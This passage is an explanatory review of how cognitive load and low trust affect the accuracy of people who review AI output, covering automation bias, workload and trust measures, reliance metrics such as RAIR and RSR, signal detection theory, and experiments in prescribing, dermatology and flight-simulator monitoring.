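# How cognitive load and low trust affect people's accuracy when they review AI output

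## What does reviewing an AI's output involve, and what are cognitive load and trust?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect. The reviewer can accept the output, change it or reject it. Doctors review suggested diagnoses and drug warnings, recruiters review scores for job applicants, and programmers approve commands that an AI agent proposes to run. How well review works depends on the reviewer's accuracy, and researchers have long suspected that accuracy falls when reviewers are under heavy mental load or distrust the system.

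Responding to a prescription alert is a simple example of reviewing an AI's output. A doctor admits a patient to hospital and enters the patient's medicines into a prescribing system. If the software finds a problem, such as a clash with another drug on the list, it shows an alert. The doctor can then remove the drug, or override the alert with a reason and prescribe it anyway. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 120 medical students used a simulated system of this kind. The students could verify an alert, which means checking it against independent evidence, by opening a standard drug reference one click away.

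### Four outcomes

The absence of an alert is also an output, because the system has in effect classed the prescription as safe. A doctor who carries on has accepted that classification. The output can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Doctor accepts the output | Doctor rejects the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output is right** | Removes a dangerous drug after a true alert, or prescribes a safe drug when no alert appears | Overrides a true alert, or drops a safe drug that the system had passed |
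| **Output is wrong** | Drops a safe drug because of a false alert, or prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared | Overrides a false alert, or spots a danger that the system missed |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Earlier automation researchers called roughly the same failures misuse and disuse.

Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation or a false alarm, as when a doctor drops a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because the system gave no alert. Both definitions require that the system contributed to the error. Many doctors would miss some drug interactions without any software, so a missed interaction alone is not evidence that the software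 misled anyone. Lyell and colleagues therefore had every student also work through some cases without alerts, and found more errors of both kinds with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

Researchers usually call the tendency behind such errors automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the definition that most researchers cite, from Mosier and colleagues, which says that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The doctor relies on the alert instead of searching for evidence. This does no harm when the alert is right, which is partly why the habit is hard to notice.

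Reviewers can sometimes edit an output instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people an online hiring task in which they could edit applicants' scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Participants who saw ethnically biased scores made more changes than those who saw unbiased scores, yet about 60% of them did not report the bias when the researchers asked about it directly. Some people evidently correct an output without being able to say what is wrong with it. Such partial acceptance doesn't fit the four-way table well, but most experiments still make people either accept or reject an output because that is easier to score.

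### Cognitive load and mental effort

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. Many researchers say mental workload instead. Working memory holds information while a person is using it, and it holds very little. In experiments by Chen and Cowan, which *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises, people tried to recall lists of words while the researchers kept them from rehearsing silently. They managed about three chunks, a chunk being anything a person already knows as a single unit. A well-learned pair of words took up no more room than one word. (An earlier study by the same researchers pointed to a limit nearer six, so three is not a constant of nature.)

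Checking a prescription can exceed that limit quickly. Three medicines make three pairs that might interact, eight make twenty-eight, and the doctor also has to consider allergies and test results. Experienced people cope by drawing on long-term memory. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, even write that the limits of working memory disappear once information is in long-term memory. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs clash recognises the pair at a glance, whereas a student has to keep both drugs and their effects in mind while looking up the rest.

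Sweller's cognitive load theory grew out of research on teaching, specifically on why novices learn so little from solving conventional problems. *Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for joint work by people and AI. The theory's most useful contribution to the study of reviewers is its distinction between what a task demands and how much effort a person puts in.

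In *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) use two mazes to distinguish mental load from mental effort. Mental load is the demand a task makes on everyone who tries it, so it is higher for maze A, which is more complex, than for maze B. Mental effort is the capacity a person allocates to the task, and it need not match the load. One person might put little effort into maze A and a lot into maze B. Another might try so hard at A that they do as well there as on B, or better. Performance is a third quantity, which depends on load, effort and what the person already knows.

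Researchers disagree somewhat about whether demand depends only on the task. Paas and Van Merriënboer treat it as constant for a given task in a given environment. Workload research tends to define it relative to the person, and *Cognitive tasks and combined statistical methods* compares the demands of the task with the resources that an operator is "willing or able to allocate". The relative definition seems more natural for reviewers, since the same list of drugs is a light load for the pharmacist and a heavy one for the student. But it also makes load depend partly on willingness, which the maze example separates from load.

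Because of this distinction, a harder task may not lead to worse performance. *Informational stress in cognitive systems* describes the resource view of attention, in which a person with spare capacity can meet a higher demand by working harder, and performance drops only when the capacity runs out. An experimenter who doubles the length of a drug list may therefore find no change in errors, either because the list was still within the students' capacity or because they tried harder. According to *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions*, research on learning shows that people who report a higher mental load do worse on a task, but the link between effort and performance is inconclusive, because two people can reach the same result with different amounts of effort.

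Reviewers can make the same error for different reasons. Two doctors might both accept the same false alert. One has eight medicines to enter and a ringing phone, and has no capacity left to check the drug reference. The other has only three medicines to enter on a quiet ward, but does not bother to check it. A shorter list would help only the first doctor.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "I trust it" can describe a feeling or an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates the two, and most later work on reviewers builds on this distinction. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, such as a doctor removing a drug when an alert appears. The paper covers automation in general, meaning technology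 that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes AI systems.

When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition of trust came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. That is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See instead treated trust as an attitude, the second of four steps they took from Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separated trust from behaviour because workload, self-confidence and time also affect what people do, and a researcher who infers trust directly from behaviour will mistake those influences for trust.

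In the prescribing system, for example, doctors must give a reason to override an alert. A hurried doctor who thinks the alerts are mostly nonsense might still remove the drug to save time, and a log of the doctor's clicks would look like trust. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have enough time to engage it.

Lee and See describe three grounds for trusting a system: performance, or how well it has worked; process, or how it works and whether its method suits the situation; and purpose, or why its designers built it. A doctor might trust an alert because earlier ones were right, because it follows the standard drug reference, or because the hospital installed it to protect patients. Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile.

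Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, and they link overtrust with misuse and distrust with disuse. By these definitions, a doctor who puts little trust in a bad alert system has calibrated trust rather than distrust. Much confusion about "low trust" comes from ignoring how good the system actually is.

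Trust can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular kinds of output. If a system issues equal numbers of interaction alerts and dose alerts, and the first are right 95% of the time and the second 65%, a doctor who expects every alert to be right 80% of the time is correct on average but trusts the interaction alerts too little and the dose alerts too much. This doctor lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that follows the abilities of particular functions (functional specificity) or changes from moment to moment (temporal specificity). They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. A reviewer who trusts an excellent system barely more than a poor one has low resolution.

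People's attitudes to automation are only loosely linked to how they behave when using it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with more trusting scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while less trusting people detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores. The questionnaire measured a general disposition rather than an attitude to one particular system, so the result does not refute Lee and See's account. However, it suggests caution about using how trusting people sound to predict who will overlook errors.

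### Complacency, automation bias and attention

In this field, complacency means monitoring a system too little when it is usually right. In a well-known example, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The word "complacency" sounds like a criticism of the crew's character. For a long time, researchers studied complacency separately from automation bias.

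Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A manual task stops when a person neglects it, whereas the automated one carries on and usually turns out fine, so people attend to the manual tasks and aren't watching when the automation fails. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, because people use the decision aid's cue in place of information they would otherwise have attended to and weighed.

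Attention in this sense means taking information in as well as looking at it. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to see that the advice was wrong, but did not take it in and made commission errors. An interface that only gets reviewers to open the drug reference might not prevent this kind of error.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and automation bias in both individuals and teams. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The second conclusion may be too strong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies and listed training among the things that can reduce the bias, though training could reduce it without preventing it. The prescribing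 experiment supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions, since the students made their errors after a clear warning always to double-check the alerts. It fits their account of competing tasks less well, because most of the students' cases involved no interruption or second task, and the errors appeared in those cases too.

### Two simple hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that cognitive load makes people accept too much AI output. Checking output takes mental capacity and accepting it takes almost none, so a reviewer who is short of capacity will stop checking. Goddard and colleagues give this some support in their review, where they list workload, task complexity and time constraint as influences on automation bias. If the hypothesis is right, load should increase omission and commission errors, and the harm should depend on how often the AI is wrong.

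Reviewers might instead compensate with extra effort, in which case moderate load would not change their accuracy. They might get worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and so accept more wrong outputs and reject more right ones. Or they might choose the easiest response, which in some alert systems is to dismiss the alert unread. That would produce underreliance.

The second hypothesis, that low trust makes people reject too much, follows from Lee and See's observation that people tend to reject automation they do not trust. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a distrustful reviewer rejects one output in five at random. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, the reviewer rejects 18 right outputs and 2 wrong ones. If it is right in only 40, the reviewer rejects 8 right outputs and 12 wrong ones. A reviewer whose distrust also leads to more checking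 could be more accurate in either case.

High cognitive load and low trust often occur together, and the hypotheses then predict opposite effects on how much people check. For example, a doctor who doubts the alerts and has forty prescriptions to finish has good reason to check the alerts but little time to do it.

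## How are load, trust and accuracy measured?

Researchers need separate measures of reviewers' cognitive load, how much they trust the system, what they do with its output, and how often their final decisions are right, because a change in one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a doctor who doubts the alerts and has forty prescriptions to finish might check more than a colleague on a quiet day, or less, or about the same.

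### Load

Researchers most commonly measure load with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score. The questionnaire is cheap and works for almost any task, but people answer it from memory, so ten minutes of overload in a long shift may barely affect the score. The average also combines demand with effort, which we separated in the previous section's maze example. A doctor who faces a hard case and gives up could get the same score as one who faces an easier case and tries hard.

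Another approach is to give people a second, very simple task and time their reactions. In the detection response task, a small motor on the skin vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button when they feel it. The more capacity the main task uses, the less is left for the button, so slower presses suggest a higher load. Researchers have mostly used the method to study distracted drivers. It gives a reading every few seconds, and people can feel the vibration without looking away from what they are reading. However, reaction times do not show what caused the load. Thinking carefully about a diagnosis and struggling with a confusing screen could slow the presses equally. The method also adds a little load of its own, and it works badly when people need their hands for the main task.

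Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets more demanding, slow theta waves (4–7 cycles per second) tend to get stronger over the front of the head, and alpha waves (8–12 cycles per second) tend to get weaker further back. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, combined the two into an index:

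workload index = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power

If theta power rises by 20% and alpha power falls by 20%, the index rises by half. Zhang and colleagues used it in an experiment in which people identified noisy images. An algorithm used only each person's EEG data to sort the images into high and low load, and its sorting matched the researchers' easy and hard labels 79% of the time. Images of medium difficulty were much harder to place. Some mismatch is expected because one person may recognise a blurry boat at once while another cannot, which is why the researchers wanted a measure specific to each person. Some of the mismatch could also be noise in the signal.

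EEG also restricts what researchers can study. Zhang and colleagues had to give people a fixed six seconds per decision and ask them to move as little as possible, and they could not use text. Many reviewers read text at their own pace, so EEG suits the laboratory better than the workplace. Few women volunteered, which the researchers attributed partly to the conductive gel, and only 6 of the 34 people in the analysis were women.

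### When measures of load disagree

People's ratings and their reaction times can lead to different conclusions about the same work. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read six short Java programs, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. The students could use the Gemini chatbot however they liked for one program of each length and had no AI for the other. After reading each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions about it without AI, but with the code still on the screen. A motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated throughout the reading and the quiz. The students then filled in the NASA-TLX and rated the task's difficulty on a single-question scale.

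The students' reaction times were 11.2% longer on the tasks with AI. The gap was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when they no longer had the chatbot. But AI did not significantly change their NASA-TLX scores (p = 0.18) or difficulty ratings (p = 0.16). It did not improve their understanding either, as they averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the quiz with AI and 3.23 without.

Typing questions to a chatbot could itself delay students' button presses, so White and colleagues removed the periods when students were typing, which made up 2.6% of the observations. Including them would have raised the slowdown to 13.5%. Nobody typed during the quiz, so typing cannot explain the slower reactions there. The slowdown appeared for all three program lengths and did not depend significantly on students' Java experience.

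White and colleagues think the chatbot added to the students' work, because they had to write questions, read long replies and compare them with the code while still trying to understand the program. Several students said they did this for complicated programs but accepted the AI's explanation of simple ones. Roughly a quarter mostly relied on the explanations instead of reading the code. The researchers suggest that such shortcuts left students with a weaker understanding of the program, which made the quiz take more effort. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it.

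The finding that students worked harder without noticing also deserves some caution. The reaction-time analysis used 8,048 button presses, whereas each student filled in the questionnaire only six times, so a modest change in self-rated workload could have gone undetected. White and colleagues also point out that higher load can come from deeper engagement, so it is not always bad. Students got full marks on about half the quizzes, which left little room for AI to improve their scores. They were also trying to understand code rather than approve or reject an AI's work, so the study does not show how the extra load would affect a reviewer's accuracy. Still, it gives employers a reason not to judge the burden of an AI tool from questionnaires alone.

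### Trust

Trust is an attitude, so the direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. McGrath and colleagues tested both with current AI applications. Scores on both scales changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. However, people may not act on their intentions, and the review notes that a high or low trust score does not by itself show good judgement.

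Many researchers measure people's behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that eight used the agreement rate and eight used the switch rate, both simple behavioural measures. The agreement rate is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed their answer to the AI's.

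When answers lie on a scale, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The doctors set the slider, saw where the AI had put it, and could then move theirs. The weight of advice is

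weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a doctor starts at 40, the AI says 80, and the doctor moves to 50. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's answer, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means the doctor adopted it fully, and a negative score means the doctor moved away from it. The measure becomes unstable when the first answer is close to the AI's, because a small change is then large relative to the gap. Küper and colleagues limited scores to between −1 and 1.

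These are all measures of reliance, although researchers sometimes call them "demonstrated trust". They can differ a lot from the trust people report in questionnaires. In Küper and colleagues' study, doctors who reported more trust gave the advice more weight, but reported trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in that weight between doctors.

One reason for the gap is that people can agree with an AI without relying on it. In the dermatology study, the doctor's final answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong in 3,611 of 5,352 cases, an agreement rate of roughly 67%. But in 3,390 of those cases, the doctor's first answer had already matched the advice in this way. In the other 221, about 4% of all cases, the doctor switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right in line with the AI. The agreement rate therefore makes these doctors look more reliant on the AI than they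 were.

Lee and See argued that time pressure and self-confidence can also make reliance differ from trust. Küper and colleagues expected confidence to have this effect but found no sign that it changed the link between trust and reliance. However, they inferred a doctor's confidence from how close their first answer was to either end of the slider, which is a rough proxy.

A trust score usually describes the system as a whole, but people accept or reject one output at a time. Asking about trust more often can narrow this gap. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people's trust ratings after each problem with whether they switched to the AI's answer on the next one. Asking about people's general readiness to trust seems less useful. The same paper cites earlier work in which this readiness did not predict reliance, though Küper and colleagues found a small effect that worked through trust in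 the particular system.

### Reliance

Switching to the AI's answer is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, so a switch rate cannot show whether someone relies on the AI at the right times. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separate the two cases. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their definitions, which in words are:

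relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Low RAIR means underreliance, and low RSR means overreliance.

Imagine a doctor who judges 100 lesions with an AI that is right about 80 of them. The doctor's first answer is wrong for 20 of those 80, and the doctor switches to the AI's answer for 12 of those 20, so RAIR is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. The doctor's first answer is right for 15 of the 20 lesions that the AI gets wrong, and the doctor keeps that answer for 12 of those 15, so RSR is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80. If the doctor changes no other answers, the doctor's accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, which is also higher than the AI's 80%.

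The dermatologists had a more extreme version of the same imbalance. They corrected 139 of 1,384 wrong first answers after right advice, a RAIR of 10%, and kept 487 of 569 right first answers after wrong advice, an RSR of 86%. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Following the AI every time would have scored 79%, although this comparison is a little unfair to the doctors because the researchers counted hesitant answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. Doctors who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, so they had higher RAIR and lower RSR.

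Both measures need an answer from before the person saw the advice. Suppose a doctor sees the AI's verdict of "malignant" and then answers "malignant". The AI may have changed the doctor's mind, or the doctor may have thought so already. Researchers can tell these cases apart if the doctor gave a first answer that differed from the AI's, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an answer before showing the advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

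Researchers can also use a person's first answer to calculate the best performance possible from combining that person's judgement with the AI's, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does. They can then compare actual performance with this ideal, and with that of the person or the AI alone.

Zhang and colleagues note that answering before seeing the AI's advice is known to reduce overreliance. Experiments that use RAIR and RSR may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in workplaces where they see it immediately. Some systems don't have this problem because their users already answer first, as when a doctor chooses a drug before getting an alert about it.

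RAIR and RSR also leave out most cases. In the dermatology study they used 1,953 of the 5,352 judgements, and the average doctor's RSR was based on two or three images. If load makes people's first answers worse, it also changes which cases count towards each measure, which makes it harder to compare people with and without load. The RAIR of a person under load might rise only because they got some easy cases wrong at first and then corrected them after seeing the AI's answer.

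Tasks with more than two possible answers need extra rules, because a person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and the person can switch from one wrong answer to another. Zhang and colleagues counted such switches as overreliance and included them when they calculated RSR.

### Accuracy

For a task with two possible answers, a reviewer's accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

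Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and r is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The formula works when there are only two options, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more options, the reviewer could reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so r would have to be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.

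A reviewer who accepts everything has a = 1 and r = 0, so their accuracy is p, the accuracy of the AI alone. That makes p the natural baseline for judging a reviewer. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer is right 88% of the time, the review has lowered accuracy.

By the same formula, a reviewer improves accuracy only by rejecting more wrong outputs than right ones, which is hard when the AI is already good. When p = 0.90, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so r has to be more than nine times the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the right outputs has to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones for accuracy to be higher than with no reviewer.

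Accuracy does not show why a reviewer makes mistakes. One reviewer may be unable to see that an output is wrong, while another sees a problem but wants stronger evidence before rejecting the output. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that human oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and that this theory can help researchers understand what affects this ability. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can determine which unfair outputs a reviewer should have caught.

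The theory treats "the AI is wrong" as the signal that a reviewer tries to detect. Every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two kinds overlap: some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer rejects an output when it looks bad enough. A rejected wrong output is a hit, and a rejected right output is a false alarm, so the hit rate is r and the false-alarm rate is 1 − a. The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are

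d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Sensitivity (d′) is how much worse wrong outputs look than right ones on average, so a reviewer who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion (c) is how bad an output must look before the reviewer rejects it. A high c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a c of 0 means they are as likely to miss a wrong output as to reject a right one.

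Readers comparing papers should check what each one treats as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also applies the theory to accepting advice, but it uses the opposite convention from the one here, so a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI's output and a positive c means a tendency to reject it.

### Three invented reviewers

Suppose three people review the output of an AI that is right 90% of the time. One is attentive, one is overloaded and one is suspicious of the AI. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

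| | a | r | Accuracy | d′ | c | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90.0% | – | – | 100 | 0 |
| Attentive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 90.5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 50 | 45 |
| Loaded | 0.95 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 0.80 | 1.24 | 80 | 45 |
| Suspicious | 0.80 | 0.79 | 79.9% | 1.65 | 0.02 | 21 | 180 |

These numbers are hypothetical. They show what would happen if load made people worse at spotting errors, and if distrust made them more likely to reject outputs without changing how well they spotted errors.

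The attentive reviewer catches 50 errors, half of the AI's total, but also rejects 45 right outputs, so they improve on the AI's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The loaded reviewer rejects just as many right outputs but catches only 20 errors, so they are less accurate than the AI alone. The suspicious reviewer catches the most errors, 79, but has the lowest accuracy because they also reject 180 right outputs. Their sensitivity is the same as the attentive reviewer's apart from rounding, and only their criterion differs. The same suspicion could improve accuracy if the AI made more errors.

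Load could instead lower the reviewer's sensitivity to 0.80 and leave their criterion at 0.82. They would then accept about 89% of right outputs and reject about 34% of wrong ones. Their accuracy would be about 83%, and they would make more errors of both kinds than the attentive reviewer. Readers cannot distinguish this case from the one in the table if an experiment reports only accuracy or only the number of missed errors.

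The best criterion depends on how often the AI is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well people work with AI, give the standard rule. In simple terms, a reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

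β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 9 in this example. At the attentive reviewer's sensitivity, that gives a c of about 1.34 and an accuracy of about 91.6%. So even the attentive reviewer rejects outputs a little too readily to maximize accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* reports a similar pattern from its model, in which a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person.

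The best c changes if accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be with a dangerous drug. If it is nine times as bad, β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is almost exactly the suspicious reviewer's c. If each accepted error counts as 9 and each needless rejection as 1, the attentive reviewer's mistakes total 495 per 1,000 outputs and the suspicious reviewer's total 369, so the suspicious reviewer would be the best of the three to employ despite being the least accurate. Researchers who report only accuracy in effect assume that both mistakes matter equally.

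### What accuracy scores can hide

People can change their criterion without changing their accuracy, as Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people had no help. Others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with an explanation or a tool for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation.

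Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy or sensitivity between the groups. However, the groups that saw recommendations all had a lower criterion than people without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people without AI. More knowledgeable participants had higher sensitivity, but knowledge made no difference to the criterion. The signal in this experiment was the theme, not an error by the AI, so a lower criterion means that people needed less evidence to say a theme was there, not that they became quicker to reject the AI's output.

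Counting only the errors that people catch is also misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Peh and colleagues warn that this scoring rewards suspicion. They recommend mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and recording how often people wrongly change the true ones.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure in practice because a good AI makes few errors for reviewers to catch. If it is right 90% of the time and a participant reviews 50 outputs, only about five are wrong. The attentive reviewer would catch two or three of them and the loaded reviewer one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Many participants will catch all five or none, and d′ is then infinite because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.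 False alarms are corrected in the same way. This makes d′ possible to calculate, but five errors are still too few to estimate one person's sensitivity well, so Peh and colleagues advise estimating it across several tasks.

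## Do harder tasks, divided attention and time pressure make reviewers miss AI errors?

Psychologists first studied this question with aircraft automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to complete four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched the gauges for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability noticed far fewer of the faults it missed than people whose software varied in reliability. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the faults the software missed very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference.

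### Watching automation while doing other work

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 people. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the needle on one of four gauges drifted out of place. The software usually detected the fault, lit a red warning light and fixed it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant made an omission error if they didn't spot the needle and press a key within ten seconds.

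For some participants, the software always caught the same share of faults, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the changeable software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the constant software kept missing many, and it made no significant difference whether the software missed two or seven faults every ten minutes. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the other group.

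Load alone cannot explain these results, because both groups had the same three tasks and had detected faults equally well when they did everything by hand. The other tasks drew people's attention from the gauges, and those whose software had constant reliability saw little reason to check them again. The instructions may also have contributed, because the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel but also to catch whatever the software missed. Some of the neglect of the gauges was therefore a reasonable response to the instructions, although many real jobs come with equally mixed ones.

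One experiment in the same report reduced people's workload by having software take over the steering or the fuel. People who were monitoring the gauges manually then reacted to faults faster and were slightly more accurate, but the gain in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance and faded with practice.

These experiments show that people overlook automation failures when other work makes them look elsewhere. Many reviewers, however, have the AI's output in front of them and have to decide whether it is correct.

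### Harder decisions

A case can be hard even for a reviewer with no other task. Zhang and colleagues studied this with the noisy images from the EEG experiment described earlier. Each of 34 people labelled 240 images, choosing from four labels. For each image, they answered alone, saw the AI's label, and then answered again. The researchers chose the images so that the AI labelled about 80% of the easy, medium and hard ones correctly, which meant the hard images were harder only for the people. They then compared each person's decisions when the EEG showed high load during the first answer with those when it showed low load.

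Under high load, people were much less likely to keep a right first answer when the AI was wrong. Their odds of keeping it, a measure called relative self-reliance, were 0.10 times the odds under low load (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, someone who keeps 90% of their right answers under low load (odds of 9 to 1) would keep about 47% under high load (odds of 0.9 to 1).

Zhang and colleagues found that people under high load were more easily misled by wrong advice but did not benefit more from right advice. The odds ratio for correcting a wrong first answer after right advice was 0.79, which did not differ significantly from 1. If people were blindly trusting the AI, simply taking its answer because the decision was too hard, they should also have accepted more right advice. Zhang and colleagues call this switching erratic. In terms of signal detection theory, it looks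 more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of criterion.

The accuracy scores show the same pattern. Under low load, people were slightly more accurate than the AI on their own, and with its advice they did better than either alone. Under high load, they were much less accurate than the AI before they saw its advice, and they remained less accurate than the AI afterwards. They would have done better by copying every AI answer, which would have given them its 80% accuracy.

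Part of the drop in self-reliance may come from how the researchers scored it. They counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, but left out cases in which someone kept a wrong answer after different wrong advice. People give more wrong first answers to hard images, so they have more chances to make a switch that lowers their score. Suppose that people keep 80% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and that they follow the AI half the time when both are wrong in different ways. If 90% of their first answers are right, their score is 76%. If only 50% are right, it is 53%, even though people are no easier to mislead. The odds ratio for that drop is about 0.37, so the scoring could explain some of the reported drop but probably not all of it.

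Zhang and colleagues varied how difficult the decision was, which is different from giving people other work to do at the same time. A noisy image is hard to judge because it leaves more than one plausible answer, and spare mental capacity may not help much when some of the evidence is missing. A distraction such as a ringing phone takes capacity away from a case the reviewer could otherwise solve. Both would probably raise measured mental workload, but a quieter office would help only with the distraction.

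Parkes, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt harder to them, but not when it was objectively more complex. An experimenter can easily make a task longer or more complex without making it feel much harder.

### Longer drug lists and interruptions

The prescribing experiment with 120 medical students is the best-known evidence that a heavier task does not always lead to more errors. The researchers published three papers about it, in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and the later two complicate the first paper's findings.

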